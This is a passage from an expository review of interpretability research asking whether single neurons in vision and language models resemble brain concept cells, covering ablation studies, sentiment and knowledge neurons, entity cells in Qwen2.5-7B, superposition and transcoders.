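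This test can be too harsh because ImageNet, the source of the photographs, gives each one a single category. A street scene with a bus in the background may therefore count as a false alarm even if the unit correctly responded to the bus. Network Dissection avoids this problem by using the object's location. However, the word "detector" suggests reliability, and Network Dissection sets a low threshold for it. The area where the unit responds and the area the object occupies need to overlap by only 4 percent of their combined size.

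### Spider-Man and *Friends*

CLIP's units are better candidates for comparison with concept cells because they respond to both pictures and written words. Goh and colleagues, who call them multimodal neurons, found the Spider-Man neuron by looking at the images that activate it most, the same method others had used to find object detectors. As the butterfly unit shows, such images may be only a small part of what activates a neuron.

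The team therefore also looked at weaker responses. They labelled more than 1,500 images that activated selected neurons to different degrees, including neurons for geographical regions, Donald Trump and mental health. They used these labels to estimate how likely an image was to belong to each category at each level of activation. The estimates show what is probably in a picture when a neuron is moderately active, which precision does not show.

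Whether a neuron looks like a single-object detector can depend on the activation level examined. Goh and colleagues found that some neurons behave distinctly differently at medium and strong activations. Suppose that 100 images activate a neuron strongly and 80 of them show Spider-Man, while 1,500 images activate it moderately and only 15 of those show him. "Spider-Man neuron" is a good label for the strong responses, but 94 percent of the images that activate the neuron at all show something else. Whether the label describes the neuron's role depends on how strongly the moderate activations affect later layers, which labelled images can't show.

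CLIP also has a neuron for the television series *Friends* that responds to Jennifer Aniston. If researchers tested it with seven pictures of her and 80 pictures of unrelated people and things, they might well call it an Aniston neuron. Pictures of the other actors or the set would reveal the mistake. Magyar and Collins raised the possibility that the patient's cell likewise coded for a memory of the programme, but they could not go back and test it with thousands more pictures, as anyone can with CLIP.

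Goh and colleagues confirmed that adding written text to a picture can make CLIP misclassify what the picture shows. These errors are consistent with CLIP's multimodal neurons, which respond to both images of a thing and its written name. The errors show that CLIP uses text to identify objects, but not that any particular neuron is responsible.

### What happens when researchers delete selective units?

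Two studies from 2018 appeared to reach opposite conclusions about whether selective units matter. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos and colleagues deleted units one at a time and measured how much accuracy fell. If the networks relied mainly on selective units, deleting those with a high CCMAS should have reduced accuracy the most. In a small network that recognised handwritten digits, CCMAS and the drop in accuracy were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of pictures in ten categories, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying highly selective units could be misleading.

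Martin notes that the negative correlation came mainly from the early layers. Units there respond to simple features, such as lines, which help to identify many classes. The early layers also had only 64 channels each, compared with 512 in the final layers, so deleting a channel removed a larger share of the layer. In the final layers, where selectivity was highest, there was no correlation.

Zhou and colleagues objected that overall accuracy is the wrong measure. In a network with 1,000 equally common classes, deleting a unit that is essential to only one class would lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), they measured the damage to each class separately. Deleting a unit often left most classes almost unaffected but clearly reduced accuracy for a few. For example, Martin describes a bed-selective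 unit that mattered for recognising bedrooms and youth hostels. The objection applies less to the CIFAR-10 result, because losing one of ten classes would lower overall accuracy by up to 10 percentage points.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether individual units matter more than random mixtures of units. They randomly rotated the axes of the network's activation space, which replaced each unit with a direction that mixed many units. Removing an original unit lowered accuracy on the worst-affected class more than removing a random direction did. The difference in overall accuracy was small. The network's units therefore seem to be partly specialised for certain classes, although few classes depend on one unit alone.

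The two studies are compatible if a selective unit helps with a few classes and other units can partly replace it. They differ more over whether selectivity reveals a unit's role. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple model to predict from a unit's selectivity scores which class its deletion would damage most. The model was right 38 percent of the time, far above chance for networks with hundreds of classes.

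Martin found a weaker link between a unit's selectivity and the effect of deleting it in a small network he trained on CIFAR-10. For each of 704 units, he compared the class for which it was most selective with the class that its deletion damaged most. The two matched for only 16 to 19 percent of units, depending on the measure, against about 10 percent for random guessing, so selectivity was a poor guide to which class deleting a unit would damage most. Single units could still matter a great deal, since deleting one destroyed 77 percent of the network's correct answers for a class.

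In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos added a term to the training objective that pushed class selectivity up or down, rather than deleting units from a finished network. Networks could become much less selective with little or no loss of accuracy, but forcing them to become more selective made them less accurate. This is strong evidence that networks don't need class-selective units to recognise objects. It is weaker evidence about whether ordinary networks use such units, because a network may rely on them even if it could have learned to do without them.

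More recent work has largely turned to asking why so many single units are not detectors. *The Inevitable Catastrophe of Neuronal Polysemanticity* (2026) uses simplified models to study how superposition could produce polysemantic neurons, which are common even in leading vision models. If superposition is the cause, a unit's false alarms may be responses to other features that share the unit, and deleting the unit would damage those features too.

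*From superposition to sparse codes* uses sparse coding, which describes each pattern of a network's activity as a combination of a few components, to look for meaningful directions in that activity. Nobody knows in advance which features a network uses, so researchers have to judge the components by how interpretable they seem. If the images that activate a component most strongly all show butterflies, researchers still need to check, as with AlexNet's butterfly unit, how many butterflies it misses, how many other things activate it, and what the network can no longer do when the component is removed.

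## Does a language model keep a named person or place in one neuron?

Researchers have looked for entity cells in language models by asking the models questions about named people. Entity cells are MLP neurons that respond consistently to one named person, place or thing. Yona and colleagues report that reversing the output of one such neuron stops a model from recalling facts about Barack Obama but not about Donald Trump. Two earlier claims, one about a sentiment neuron and one about "knowledge neurons", also seemed to tie a concept or a fact to very few units, but later tests weakened both.

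### The sentiment neuron

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network with 4,096 hidden units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. They then had it read film reviews and used its final state to judge whether each review was positive. A threshold on one unit classified 92.30 percent of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 percent for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. Fixing this unit at a positive or negative value made the network write correspondingly positive or negative reviews. Radford and colleagues concluded that the unit held almost everything the network retained about sentiment.

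In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) trained new classifiers with and without the unit. The table gives the percentage of reviews each classifier got right.

| Units available to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Amazon | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
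| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Removing the sentiment neuron lowered the classifier's accuracy by less than one percentage point on every dataset. On the Stanford reviews, 100 units picked at random usually did better than the sentiment neuron alone. Both the sentiment neuron by itself and the other units together contained nearly all the information about sentiment.

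Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit only from the classifier's input, so they did not test whether the network used it to generate text. Their result does not contradict the finding that the unit can steer the generated text. When they trained the network again, they found another sentiment neuron, but with the opposite sign, so the original was not an accident of one training run.

Research on newer models has looked for directions instead of single neurons. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* reports that one direction captures most of the difference between positive and negative text in a range of models, and that changing activity along it affects their behaviour. Sentiment can therefore be summarised by a single number that is not the activation of a single neuron.

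### A few neurons for each fact

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for neurons that express individual facts in BERT, a model that fills in missing words. BERT has 12 layers with 3,072 MLP neurons each. For a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", they gave each neuron the score

attribution = w × ∫₀¹ P′(αw) dα

where w is the neuron's normal activation, P is the probability of the right answer as a function of that activation, and P′ is its rate of change. The score equals P(w) − P(0), which is the probability that the right answer loses when that neuron alone is silent.

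For each fact, the researchers kept the high-scoring neurons that most wordings had in common. They found an average of 4.13 of these "knowledge neurons" per fact across 27,738 facts. Silencing them lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 percent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 percent.

The number of neurons is small partly because Dai and colleagues adjusted a cut-off for each relation until the average was between two and five. The silencing test also partly repeats the selection, since they had chosen neurons whose silencing makes the right answer less likely. Two facts about the same relation, such as two capitals, shared an average of 1.23 neurons, compared with 0.09 for facts about different relations. Some of the neurons may therefore have more to do with capitals than with Ireland.

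In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) used the same method on grammar and found one neuron in BERT for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Editing such neurons changed the probabilities of singular and plural words, but it reversed the model's choice between the right and wrong forms in at most 5.2 percent of cases. They also cite an evaluation in which editing knowledge neurons changed a factual answer as intended in only 1.66 to 47.86 percent of cases, depending on the model and dataset. They conclude that the neurons hold patterns of word use instead of knowledge. The low success rates show that a few neurons seldom determine the answer, but whether a pattern linking "Ireland" and "capital" to "Dublin" counts as knowledge depends partly on how knowledge is defined.

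A neuron that holds a fact should matter however someone words the question. Chen, Cao and colleagues tested this in *Knowledge Localization* (2024) by comparing the neurons found for different wordings of the same fact. In Llama-3-8B, 77 percent of facts had neurons that were inconsistent across wordings under all three search methods. For these facts, erasing the neurons for one wording almost never erased the answer to another, with a success score of 0.04 out of 1. Erasing the neurons for all the wordings raised the score to 0.40 but more than doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text.

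The opposite problem is that the same neurons can turn up for unrelated facts. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) applied Dai and colleagues' method to the last layer of GPT-2 Small. Eight neurons were each among the top 20 for at least 16 of 20 prompts. Silencing the top 20 neurons for each prompt raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average. Balogh explains that many of these neurons push the model towards common words such as "the", so they influence every answer without storing any of them. This result covers only one layer of a small model, so it doesn't show that Dai and colleagues were wrong about BERT.

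The claim that small groups of neurons control a model's behavior has held up better than the claim that they store facts. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 100 MLP neurons are enough to control whether a model makes verbs agree with their subjects. When a model must name the capital of the state a city is in, small sets of neurons carry out the step from city to state, and changing their activity changes the answer.

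### The search for entity cells

Yona and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to an entity regardless of what is asked about it. They tested seven models from five families on 200 popular entities, including people, places and films. Their prompts paired each entity with different attributes, as in "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The location of Donald Trump". They recorded every MLP neuron's activation at the last token of the name.

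Some neurons are always more active than others, so the researchers normalised each activation by subtracting the neuron's mean over 399 general prompts and dividing by its standard deviation over those prompts. They then ranked all neurons by a stability score:

stability = (mean normalised activation)² / standard deviation of the normalised activation

The mean and standard deviation in this formula are over the prompts about one entity. A neuron scores highly if its activation is far from its usual level and barely changes between prompts. The highest-scoring neuron became the candidate cell for that entity.

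In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, 99 percent of the candidates were in layers 0 to 5. The two exceptions were for "Power" and "Saw", titles that are also ordinary words.

### Could a neuron come top by chance?

The researchers list 100 attributes but used only two prompts per entity. With so few prompts, a weakly active neuron can get the highest score by luck. Suppose one neuron has normalised activations of 10 and 12. Its mean is 11 and its standard deviation is 1 (half the gap between the two values), so its score is 121. Another neuron has activations of 3.00 and 3.02. Its mean is 3.01, but its standard deviation is 0.01, so its score is about 906.

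Based on the neuron numbers in the paper, Qwen2.5-7B has about 19,000 MLP neurons per layer, or about 530,000 in total. With that many neurons, some will have almost identical activations on two prompts by chance. Testing more prompts would rule out most of these matches, because a chance match is unlikely to hold across 100 attributes.

Luck can't explain the whole result, however. If it did, the top neurons would be spread evenly over the layers, with only about 21 percent in the first six. Yona and colleagues also repeated the search in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a version trained further to follow instructions, and found the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 entities. A chance match between two activations would probably not survive the changes this training makes to a model's weights.

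The score may favour early layers. By then the model has had little chance to mix information from "origin" or "location" into the token for "Trump", so activations should vary little between prompts. A small standard deviation raises the score even if the neuron has no special role for that entity. This can't be the full explanation, because the top neurons in the other model families are more spread out and tend to be in deeper layers.

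### Does the neuron respond to other names?

The general prompts used for normalisation do not show whether a neuron prefers Obama to other people. For "The Eiffel Tower is located in", the researchers recorded the activation at the last token, "in", not at the name, so a neuron that fired at every famous name would look unusually active for Obama.

This is unlikely for most of the candidates, since the list contains 197 different neurons for 200 entities. But a neuron could rank first for one entity and still respond strongly to many others. Yona and colleagues report how stable each candidate's response to its own entity is, but not how it responded to the other 199, so they have not measured its selectivity. Doing so would take little compute, because each prompt produces an activation for every neuron, and the 400 prompts from the search would be enough to measure every candidate's response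 to all 200 entities.

The three shared neurons show that some candidates do respond to more than one entity.

| Shared neuron | Entities | Did it pass the suppression test? |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, neuron 7726 | Japan and the Empire of Japan | Yes for both |
| Layer 2, neuron 10473 | Madrid and Atlético de Madrid | Yes for both |
| Layer 2, neuron 17460 | Troy and Helen of Troy | Only for Troy |

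In the suppression test, the researchers reversed the neuron's activation and checked whether the model stopped recalling the entity. Neuron 10473 passed for both a city and a football club, so it can't be exclusive to either.

The researchers recorded activations at the last word of each name, and the names in each pair end with the same word, so these neurons may detect the words "Japan", "Madrid" and "Troy". But the entities in each pair are also related, much like the two actresses who activated one patient's concept cell. The club's nickname, "Atleti", could help to separate these explanations, because a neuron that detects the word "Madrid" should not respond to it.

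Other results suggest that these neurons don't simply detect words. Mexico and New Mexico have different top neurons even though their names end in the same word. The researchers found one neuron for most misspellings and variants of "Barack Obama", another for both "FBI" and the bureau's full name, and another for "Paris" in several languages and scripts. These are good signs of invariance, but the researchers illustrated each kind of variation with only one entity.

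*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) proposes two conditions for a part of a network to represent a concept. The part must be active for instances of the concept, and removing or changing it must remove or change the concept's role in the network's predictions. The shared Madrid neuron could meet both conditions for the city and for the club, because neither condition requires a neuron to represent only one concept. Freiesleben judged the evidence that single units represent human concepts to be very weak, partly because the units often lacked the right role in predictions. The causal tests by Yona and colleagues are therefore the most important part of their case.

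### What does reversing a neuron show?

Yona and colleagues suppressed a candidate cell by multiplying its activation by numbers from 1 down to −3. A multiplier of 0 silences the cell. Negative multipliers make it subtract its usual vector from the residual stream instead of adding it.

Reversing the Obama neuron, at a setting of −3, reduced the model's recall of facts about him from 1.0 to 0.123, on a scale whose baseline is the model's answers about unfamiliar names. Recall of facts about Trump fell only from 1.0 to 0.996. Of the 200 candidates, 131 passed the test, including 26 of 48 people and 56 of 82 places.

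This shows that many candidates can affect recall of the matching entity, but not that recall depends on them. A neuron at −3 has moved four times as far from its normal activation as a silent one, so it may be able to cancel the contributions of other neurons that also represent the entity.

Such groups exist for other tasks. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched Llama-3.1-8B for neurons that repeatedly influence the same predictions. They found six, spread over six layers, that make the model choose a word beginning with a vowel after "an". Silencing one did almost nothing, but silencing several began to disrupt the prediction. When the researchers kept these six, along with four neurons that rank among the most important for more than 20 percent of all prompts, and silenced all the other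 MLP neurons in those layers, the predictions stayed nearly the same.

The table compares two hypothetical models, one in which a single neuron provides the whole signal for Obama and one in which six neurons contribute equally. It shows how much of the signal is left after a researcher changes one neuron.

| Multiplier | One neuron provides the whole signal | Six neurons contribute equally |
|---|---|---|
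| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0 | 0% | 83% |
| −1 | −100% | 67% |
| −3 | −300% | 33% |

At −3, changing just one of six neurons that share the signal could remove two thirds of it, so that neuron might pass the suppression test. The comparison is clearest at 0, where the whole signal disappears if one neuron carries it, but most of it remains if six neurons share it.

Silencing a neuron can also make it look less important than it is. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied how four language models judge statements true or false. They found "counterweights", parts of a model that normally oppose the neurons behind the judgement. When the researchers weakened those neurons' signal, the counterweights' opposition weakened too, so some of the original behaviour survived.

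Ahmad and colleagues express every intervention as a dose. A dose of 1 is the neuron's normal activation, and −1 is its activation for a contrasting prompt, such as a false statement instead of a true one. If the Obama neuron's activation is about zero for other people, silencing it is a dose of −1, and multiplying its activation by −3 is a dose of −7. In their experiments, the counterweights' response was linear only between −1 and 1 and levelled off beyond that range. An effect at −7 is therefore a poor guide to what the neuron does at normal activations.

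The same study shows that a single neuron can have a large effect while its activation stays within its normal range. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, replacing one neuron's activation with its value on the opposite statement reduced the model's preference for the right verdict by 52.7 percent. Yona and colleagues could apply this method to the Obama neuron by giving it the activation it has for another president.

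### Restoring an answer without the name

Yona and colleagues also tested whether activating a neuron could make the model retrieve facts about an entity that the question didn't name. They took questions about the 131 entities that had passed the suppression test and replaced each name with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?". They then set the model's internal state at X to an average over many entities and changed the activation of the neuron that matched the missing name.

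An answer counted as correct if its first token was among the model's five most likely next tokens. With the real names in place, the model answered 109 of 262 questions correctly, and the researchers used these 109 for their main comparison. The table shows how often it answered them correctly after the name was replaced.

| State at X | Correct answers out of 109 |
|---|---|
| Average entity only | 1.8% |
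| Average entity with another entity's cell | 1.8% |
| Average entity with the matching cell | 63.3% |

The comparison with another entity's neuron shows that strongly activating just any of these neurons is not enough to restore an answer. Activating a single neuron restored an answer for 41 of the 79 entities these questions were about. Activating the top five neurons raised this only to 42.

The success rate depends partly on how the researchers set the strength. They used the formula

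new activation = m + s(v − m)

where m is the activation for the average entity, v is the cell's value for the matching entity, and s is the strength. They tried nine strengths from 1 to 200 and kept the best one for each entity. If a wrong cell had an independent 1.8 percent chance of success at each strength, it would succeed at one or more of them about 15 percent of the time. Picking the best strength therefore can't explain a rate of 63.3 percent.

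High strengths make it harder to conclude that one neuron is normally enough. In the invented group of six, a neuron set to six times its usual contribution would contribute as much as the whole group normally does. At a strength of 1, the neuron has only its normal activation for that entity, so the success rate at this strength would be the best measure of what a single neuron contributes in ordinary use.

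The test also starts from an average entity, so the model's state already indicates that X is some kind of entity, and the neuron only has to make it more like a particular one. Yona and colleagues describe the test this way and do not claim that one neuron builds the entity from nothing.

They also warn that word associations could explain the result. If the Obama neuron makes "Michelle" more likely in any context, the name could reach the top five without the model having understood the question. A better check would be to inject the same cell for many questions and see whether the answer changes from "Michelle" to "Hawaii" when the question changes from Obama's wife to his birthplace.

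Measuring the model's answers is a stronger test than reading its internal state. In *Psychological Concept Neurons*, Harada and Hamada (2026) changed large sets of neurons that responded selectively to descriptions of personality traits. These changes often led a simple classifier to detect the intended trait in the model's internal state, with success rates above 80 percent for some traits. Their effect on the labels the model produced was weaker and often extended to other traits.

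### Weaker results in other models

The evidence for single entity cells is stronger in some of the seven models than in others. The next table compares Qwen2.5-7B with models from the four other families. To pass the table's injection test, an entity's top five neurons had to restore at least 30 percent of the answer's usual probability and clearly outperform the controls.

| Model | Passed the suppression test, out of 200 | Also passed the injection test |
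|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

In Qwen2.5-7B, 38 percent of the entities passed both tests, compared with 2.5 percent in the Llama and Mistral models. OLMo-7B did better on injection, but reversing its neurons also affected recall of the control entity. Qwen3-8B gave weaker causal results than Qwen2.5-7B, though the two models are from the same family.

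Yona and colleagues suggest that differences in training data or architecture may be responsible. Other models may instead spread each entity over more neurons, which a search for the single most stable neuron would miss. Shilov and colleagues' results make this plausible for Llama. But the groups of neurons they describe support functions such as grammar and arithmetic, and 128 or fewer neurons could explain a single layer's contribution for only 10.3 percent of prompts.

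### More entities than neurons?

The first six layers of Qwen2.5-7B have about 114,000 MLP neurons, easily enough for each of the 200 popular entities that Yona and colleagues tested to have its own. Nobody has counted how many entities the model can recall, so it is unclear whether there are enough neurons for all of them.

| Entities the model can recall | Average number per neuron in layers 0 to 5 |
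|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.09 |
| 100,000 | 0.9 |
| 1 million | 9 |

Dedicated neurons for 100,000 entities would take up nearly 90 percent of these layers, leaving few for anything else. Some early neurons have other functions, at least in Llama-3.1-8B, where Shilov and colleagues found groups in the first layers that detect plural endings and adverbs. With a million entities, most would have to share neurons.

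Sharing neurons among entities greatly increases the number of possible codes, as in the six-unit example, since 114,000 neurons can form about 6.5 billion pairs. A model could also have dedicated neurons for the most famous entities and a distributed code for the rest. This would fit the results of Yona and colleagues, which were clearest for popular entities. Running the same tests on obscure people and places would show whether and where the single-neuron effects stop.

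### Access to facts stored elsewhere

Yona and colleagues think an entity cell helps to establish which entity the text is about, and that circuits elsewhere in the model then supply the facts. They compare the cells to a vocabulary of entities, and do not claim that a cell contains everything the model has learned about its entity.

The structure of an MLP neuron fits this reading. The Obama neuron adds the same vector to the residual stream whether the question is about his wife or his birthplace, so other parts of the model must use the question to select the right answer. The vector could act as a label that later layers connect to "Michelle" and "Hawaii". It could also contain some information about both, in overlapping directions, and later layers could select the relevant part.

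Neither the suppression test nor the injection test can show whether the neuron holds the facts about Obama or only provides access to them. Reversing the neuron makes the model's answers worse whether it removes the facts or only blocks access to them. Similarly, the patient in Lettvin's story would forget his mother whether the surgeon had removed his memories of her or only his means of reaching them.

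Researchers could test this by silencing the Obama neuron and asking, without naming him, where the US president elected in 2008 was born. If the model still answered "Hawaii", the fact could not be stored only in that neuron. A wrong answer would be harder to interpret, because the model might normally use the same neuron to work out whom the description refers to.

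## Where does the comparison between brain cells and artificial units break down?

Researchers can silence the Obama neuron in Qwen2.5-7B, ask the model a thousand questions and then restore the neuron, but nobody can do this with a neuron in a patient's hippocampus. The two kinds of unit also differ in how much energy they use and in how easily researchers can replace them with a better unit of explanation. Some of these differences make a selective response more informative in the brain than in a network, and others make it less informative.

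### Small samples by necessity or by choice

Researchers can learn almost nothing about the sparseness of a single cell from one session with a patient. In a network, a unit with a sparseness of 0.1 percent would respond to about 1,000 of a million inputs, which is enough to measure its sparseness to within about 3 percent of its true value.

Magyar and Collins compensate for the shortage of pictures by pooling many cells. Their method needs only the number of units that responded to no pictures, one picture, two pictures and so on, which researchers could also count in an artificial network. The researchers would draw 42 units and 88 pictures at random, as in an average session of the 2006 data, apply a threshold, count the responses, and repeat this for 34 sessions. They could then compare the method's estimate of sparseness with the true value, measured on the full set of inputs. They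 could also imitate other problems with the recordings, for instance by merging two units or leaving out every unit that stayed at zero.

The check would be useful because the fitted populations may not be real groups of cells. Magyar and Collins present their model as an approximation, and a model in which sparseness varies smoothly between cells fits about as well as one with two populations. If sparseness followed a gamma distribution (a skewed curve with many low values and a long tail) with a mean of 0.26 percent and a shape parameter of 0.21, the expected numbers of hippocampal units with zero, one, two, three, and four or more responses would be about 1,013, 116, 38, 15 and 12. The real numbers were 1,019, 113, 30, 17 and 15. Under this smooth model, nearly two thirds of the cells would still have a sparseness below 0.1 percent, but there would be no separate group of more active cells.

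Testing the method on an artificial network can show how often it finds two populations when there is really one broad distribution, but not which distribution the hippocampus has.

Access also affects how reliable each kind of result is. A test with 721,536 photographs showed that AlexNet's butterfly unit is not a butterfly detector, and no concept cell has been through a test that large. Evidence that an artificial unit is not a detector is therefore usually stronger than evidence that a brain cell is one.

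### Three features in two dimensions

A network layer has a fixed number of neurons, and training rewards it for representing as many useful features as it can. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied what this does to a tiny network that must squeeze a list of features, x, into fewer numbers and then recover it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here each column of W is an arrow that represents one feature, b is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The simplest interesting case has three features and two dimensions. If the features are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement is three arrows of length 1 pointing 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, the network measures how far the current state points along that feature's arrow. Any two arrows have an overlap (dot product) of −0.5, so switching on one feature lowers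 the readings of the other two by 0.5 each.

The next table works through the case in which features are either on (1) or off (0) and the constants are zero.

| Features that are on | Readings for features 1, 2 and 3 | After ReLU | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 |

When only one feature is on, all the interference is negative and ReLU removes it. Errors appear only when features coincide.

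The network could instead give features 1 and 2 a dimension each and drop feature 3. It can then do no better than output a constant for feature 3. If each feature is on with probability p, independently of the others, the average error is p − p² for dropping feature 3 and 1.5p² + 1.5p³ for the triangle.

| Chance that each feature is on | Error if the network drops one feature | Error with the triangle |
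|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.017 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.00015 |

The two are equal at p = 1/3. Below that, superposition does better by a growing margin, because the loss from a missing feature falls in proportion to p, while the loss from interference falls roughly in proportion to p².

ReLU is essential to this result. For a network without it, Elhage and colleagues give a loss with two parts:

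loss ∼ Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

where I is a feature's importance and W its arrow. The first part penalises features that the network fails to represent, and the second penalises overlap. With equal importance, dropping one feature costs 1. The triangle has six ordered pairs of arrows, each costing 0.25, for a total of 1.5, so sharing doesn't pay.

In spaces with more dimensions, many arrows can be almost perpendicular to each other. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, report that the average squared overlap is inversely proportional to the number of dimensions, so two random arrows in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/64. They found strong superposition in four families of open language models.

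A network need not represent every feature, though. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) distinguishes full representation from a partial phase, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions but still leaves some out. Larger models may still have too few dimensions. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) argues that ordinary text contains a long tail of useful concepts, so the number of features a model must encode grows with its capacity.

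### Paying for units or paying for spikes

A brain uses more energy when its neurons are more active, whereas a standard network layer does the same arithmetic whether an activation is zero or large. Magyar and Collins cite work by Attwell and Laughlin and by Lennie, which found that neurons use the least energy to transmit a given amount of information when their sparseness is a few percent.

An invented example shows why the best value is neither a half nor almost zero. An on-off cell that is on for a fraction p of the time can convey at most

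H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits at each moment. Suppose that keeping the cell alive costs 1 unit of energy per moment and being on costs another 100.

| Share of time on | Bits | Average energy | Bits per unit of energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 51 | 0.020 |
| 3% | 0.19 | 4 | 0.049 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 1.1 | 0.010 |

A very quiet cell conveys little information relative to the energy needed to keep it alive. The most energy-efficient value, a few percent, is close to the 2.6 percent that Magyar and Collins fitted for their more active hippocampal population, but far above the 0.1 percent they fitted for the rest. Saving energy therefore probably isn't the only reason most of these cells are so quiet. Another could be keeping the memories of similar people distinct.

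The energy argument is about a limit on how many cells are active, whereas superposition is a response to having too few units. The medial temporal lobe (MTL) has about a billion neurons, which is 1,000 per concept even for a million concepts, so it has much less need than a network to make unrelated things share a unit. If nothing else is known about either unit, a response to one concept is therefore better evidence of a dedicated unit in the MTL than in a crowded network layer.

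The brain and the toy networks also seem to combine different kinds of features. In the toy networks, features that never occur together tend to share a dimension, in opposite directions, because they can't interfere. Features that often occur together get perpendicular directions when there is room. Concept cells show almost the reverse pattern, since one cell may respond to associated people, such as Jennifer Aniston and Lisa Kudrow. This fits better with a memory system that links associated people than with one that is short of units. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the toy networks also place correlated features side by side when they run out of perpendicular directions, and researchers have mostly looked for a cell's additional responses among related people.

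### Why should a neuron be the right unit at all?

A pattern of activity over two neurons can be described along any pair of axes, just as a position on a map can be given relative to north or to a coastline. Treating single neurons as special requires a reason to prefer the axes that each measure one neuron's activity.

An MLP block applies its nonlinear step, such as ReLU, to each neuron separately. Suppose two neurons have totals of 1 and −1 before ReLU, which turns them into 1 and 0. Measured on axes rotated by 45 degrees, the same pair of totals is about 1.41 and 0. ReLU leaves these values unchanged, and rotating the axes back gives 1 and −1. Because the result depends on the axes, the original ones are part of how the network computes. Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis.

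The residual stream has no such step. If someone rotated it and adjusted all the weights that write to it and read from it, the model would produce the same outputs, but each coordinate would represent something else. Elhage and colleagues conclude that asking whether a single coordinate is interpretable makes sense only in a privileged basis. Even in such a basis, superposition can keep features from lining up with neurons.

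Arora and colleagues measured how much the choice of axes matters by looking for the smallest set of units that preserved Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour on subject-verb agreement. Sets of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than sets of coordinates from the MLP block's output, which consists of the same activations mixed by fixed weights. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately.

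A similar argument applies to a spiking cell. It adds up its inputs and fires if the total passes its threshold, and the cells it connects to receive the spikes, not the total. Calvo Tapia, Tyukin and Makarov (2021), in *Universal principles justify the existence of concept cells*, model this as

y = max(0, w · s − θ)

where s is the list of inputs, w the strengths of the cell's connections and θ its threshold. A mixture such as "half of cell A minus half of cell B" has no threshold and sends no spikes, unless another cell computes it.

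For this reason, the case for treating brain cells as natural units is at least as strong as the case for MLP neurons, and stronger than the case for coordinates of the residual stream. But the argument is about where computation happens, so it gives no reason to expect one concept per cell. A unit recorded in a patient may also be a mixture of two cells with separate thresholds.

### Neurons or learned features?

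Superposition led many interpretability researchers to stop using neurons as their units of analysis and train replacements. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild a layer's activity from a few active elements in a much larger set. A transcoder also uses a few active elements from a larger set, but it predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input. Researchers call these elements features and hope that each has one meaning.

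Work from 2026 has made the choice less clear. Arora and colleagues found that sets of MLP neurons describing the agreement behaviour could be as small and as faithful as sets of autoencoder features. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) then compared neurons with transcoders for models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. They treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate units, and in most tests kept only the strongest activations at each token.

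| Test | Which did better? |
|---|---|
| Reproducing the MLP block's output | Transcoders |
| Preserving the model's predictions | Neurons, after training a simple linear correction |
| Consistent meaning among a unit's strongest activations | About equal |
| Consistent meaning across a unit's whole range | Transcoders |
| Identifying 113 properties of text from a few units | Neurons, equal or better |
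| Responding to specific two-word phrases | Transcoders |

A neuron can come close to the Aniston unit's perfect score in a limited test and still respond most strongly to something else. For each of 1,500 phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the neuron that best separated text with the phrase from text without it. These neurons had an average area under the ROC curve of 0.988, but the text that activated each one most strongly almost never contained the phrase. For transcoder features, it did in 75.6 percent of cases.

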